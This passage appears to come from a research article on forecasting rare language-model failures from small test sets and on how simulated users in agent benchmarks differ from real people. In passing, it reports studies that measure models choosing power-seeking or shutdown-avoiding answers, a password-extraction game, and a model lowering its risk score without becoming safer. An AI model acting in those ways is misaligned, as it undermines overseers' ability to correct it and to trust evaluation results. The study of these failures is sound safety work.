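| Method | Average error, in powers of ten | Forecasts that were too low |
|---|---|---|
| Line through the ten highest scores | 1.7 | 34% |
| Log-normal fit to all scores | 2.4 | 72% |

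An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50, and one of 2.4 is a factor of 250. The paper also reports that 72% of the line's forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. The method is therefore usually close but sometimes far off, and a developer with a single test set can't tell directly which case applies.

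The line's advantage over the log-normal fit was larger when forecasting the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a set threshold. With 1,000 test queries, the average error was 0.76 powers of ten for the line and 4.04 for the log-normal fit. For aggregate risk, also forecast from 1,000 queries, the errors were 1.3 for the line and 2.5 for the log-normal fit.

A smaller experiment used repeated sampling, which comes closer to measuring real harm. The team drew at least 100 outputs for each of 10,000 queries to Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a keyword specific to the substance. The average error was only 0.17 powers of ten, but these probabilities were much larger than those in the main test, which leaves less room for error on a logarithmic scale.

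Jones and colleagues also forecast misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They varied the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, and measured how often the model chose the misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question. Their forecasts of the worst-case probability had an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. They caution that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does in open-ended use.

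### Test queries and real queries

All these forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. In the experiments, the same model wrote both sets, so the assumption held by design. The results show that a small sample of model-written queries can predict failures in a larger sample of them, but the experiments did not test predictions for queries written by people.

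If the model that writes the queries produces dangerous ones too rarely, the forecast is too low, for the same reason that a crash rate estimated from overly safe simulated traffic is too low. Suppose every query in the upper tail of the example is 100 times as common among real users as among the model-written queries. The worst of 100,000 real queries would then correspond to the worst of 10 million model-written ones, and its elicitation probability would be 16% instead of 1.7%.

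A forecast can also fail when test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Suppose one query in 50,000 is of an unusual kind that causes a failure half the time. A test of 999 queries has a 2% chance of including one, while a deployment of 100,000 has an 86% chance. The ten highest test scores would almost certainly come from ordinary queries, and a line fitted to those scores could not reveal the unusual kind.

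Schwarzer and Niekum tested forecasts on real prompts, which were marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that a model's reply began with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 powers of ten). They had extrapolated only from 250 prompts to 2,050. They had also split the prompts at random, so a difference between the test and deployment distributions cannot explain the error.

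They also tested such a difference directly, in a game where users try to make a model reveal a password. When the test contained only the mildest kind of attempt and the deployment contained the other kinds, the squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two distributions can differ by any amount far enough into the tail, however small the KL divergence between them.

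Their remedy is to retrain the model until its highest scores follow the line more closely. This reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments, one with a language model and one with an agent in a simple grid world. The retraining works only for kinds of input in the training set. They also warn that a model could learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply.

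Measuring each query better doesn't remove the assumption either. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates elicitation probabilities more efficiently and then extrapolates to unseen queries. Its data were 309 harmful requests, each in 25 paraphrases. A random 30% of the paraphrases formed the test and the other 70% the deployment, so the deployment queries were almost all new wordings of requests already in the test.

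Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release instead of using model-written ones, though they note that attackers adapt and more capable models attract new uses. Realistic prompts alone are also not enough for very rare behaviors. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates how often behaviors occur under realistic prompts, loses resolution as those behaviors become rarer.

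### Simulated users in agent tests

A tester can send a recorded query to a new model unchanged, but cannot replay a recorded conversation this way, because what a user writes next depends on the agent's last reply. Tests of conversational agents therefore often use a second language model to play the user. This simulated user is a closed-loop behavior model, like the simulated drivers around a self-driving car.

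*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer requests for an airline and an online store. In the study, 451 people and 31 simulators worked through the same 165 tasks with the same agent. The table shows the share of users' messages that contained certain kinds of behavior.

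| Behavior | People | Simulated by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short message | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expression of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Change of strategy | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The simulators also used less accusatory language. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users, so its failure rate was 36.4% with people and as low as 22.2% in simulation. The ratio of simulated to real failure rates, r, was therefore about 0.6 for the simulator with the highest completion rate. These failures are common, and the benchmark's definition of failure is doubtful, since participants judged that 70.6% of the conversations it scored as failures were successful.

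Simulated users can also make an agent look worse than it is. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, selected 18 retail tasks from the same benchmark at six levels of difficulty. On tasks where the agent always failed with simulated users, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Some of the first gap is probably due to chance, because the team sorted tasks by only five simulated runs each. In 45 failed conversations of each kind, the user alone was responsible for 62.2% of failures with people but 40.0% in simulation. Tests with simulated users therefore miss some of the misunderstandings and partial answers that an agent has to handle.

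In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared whole distributions. They sorted real and simulated conversations into 500 clusters of similar user behavior, using 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. On coding, the best of 24 simulators had a KL divergence of 0.26 from real users, about ten times the 0.025 between two groups of real users. The simulator they examined most closely, Gemini 3.1 Pro, lacked terse and commanding users and had too many grateful ones. But an average cluster holds one conversation in 500, so this method cannot measure behavior that occurs once in 100,000 conversations.

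Anger is hard to assess even at ordinary frequencies. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) labeled emotions and feedback in about 1,000 real conversations and in simulated versions of the same tasks. Simulated users gave much more positive feedback than real users did. The emotions of the closest simulator differed from those of real users by a total variation distance of only 2.1%, but an emotion found in 1% of real sentences could still be missing from that simulator.

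Developers can make simulated users more realistic on average. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes a program that evolves instructions for simulated users by comparing their conversations with real ones. This raised the average overlap between the simulated and human distributions of 19 measured features from 56% to 79%. Judges identified the improved users as human 80.4% of the time, about as often as they did real people. As with simulated crashes, however, the realism of a simulated behavior does not show how often it occurs in reality.

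Other tests simulate difficult users. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) simulates users who are impatient, wander off topic or ask for services that don't exist, and reports that agents do worse with them. Singh, Saeidi and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Emotion-Bench*, give simulated users emotions such as anger, fear or sadness in 580 tasks. The best agent completed 78.6% of tasks on average, but only 66.5% in all three attempts. When a different language model played the users, the best averages fell to 55.9% and 32.2%.

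To turn such results into a failure rate, a tester would also need to know how often real users behave in each of these ways, as with stress tests in traffic. None of these studies compares how often real and simulated users show the rare confusion, rage or self-contradiction that leads to a serious failure. Zhou and colleagues collected 495 conversations with people, a sample with only a 5% chance of including a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 conversations. Their participants were also playing customers from written instructions, so they had less reason to become angry than someone who had really lost a refund.
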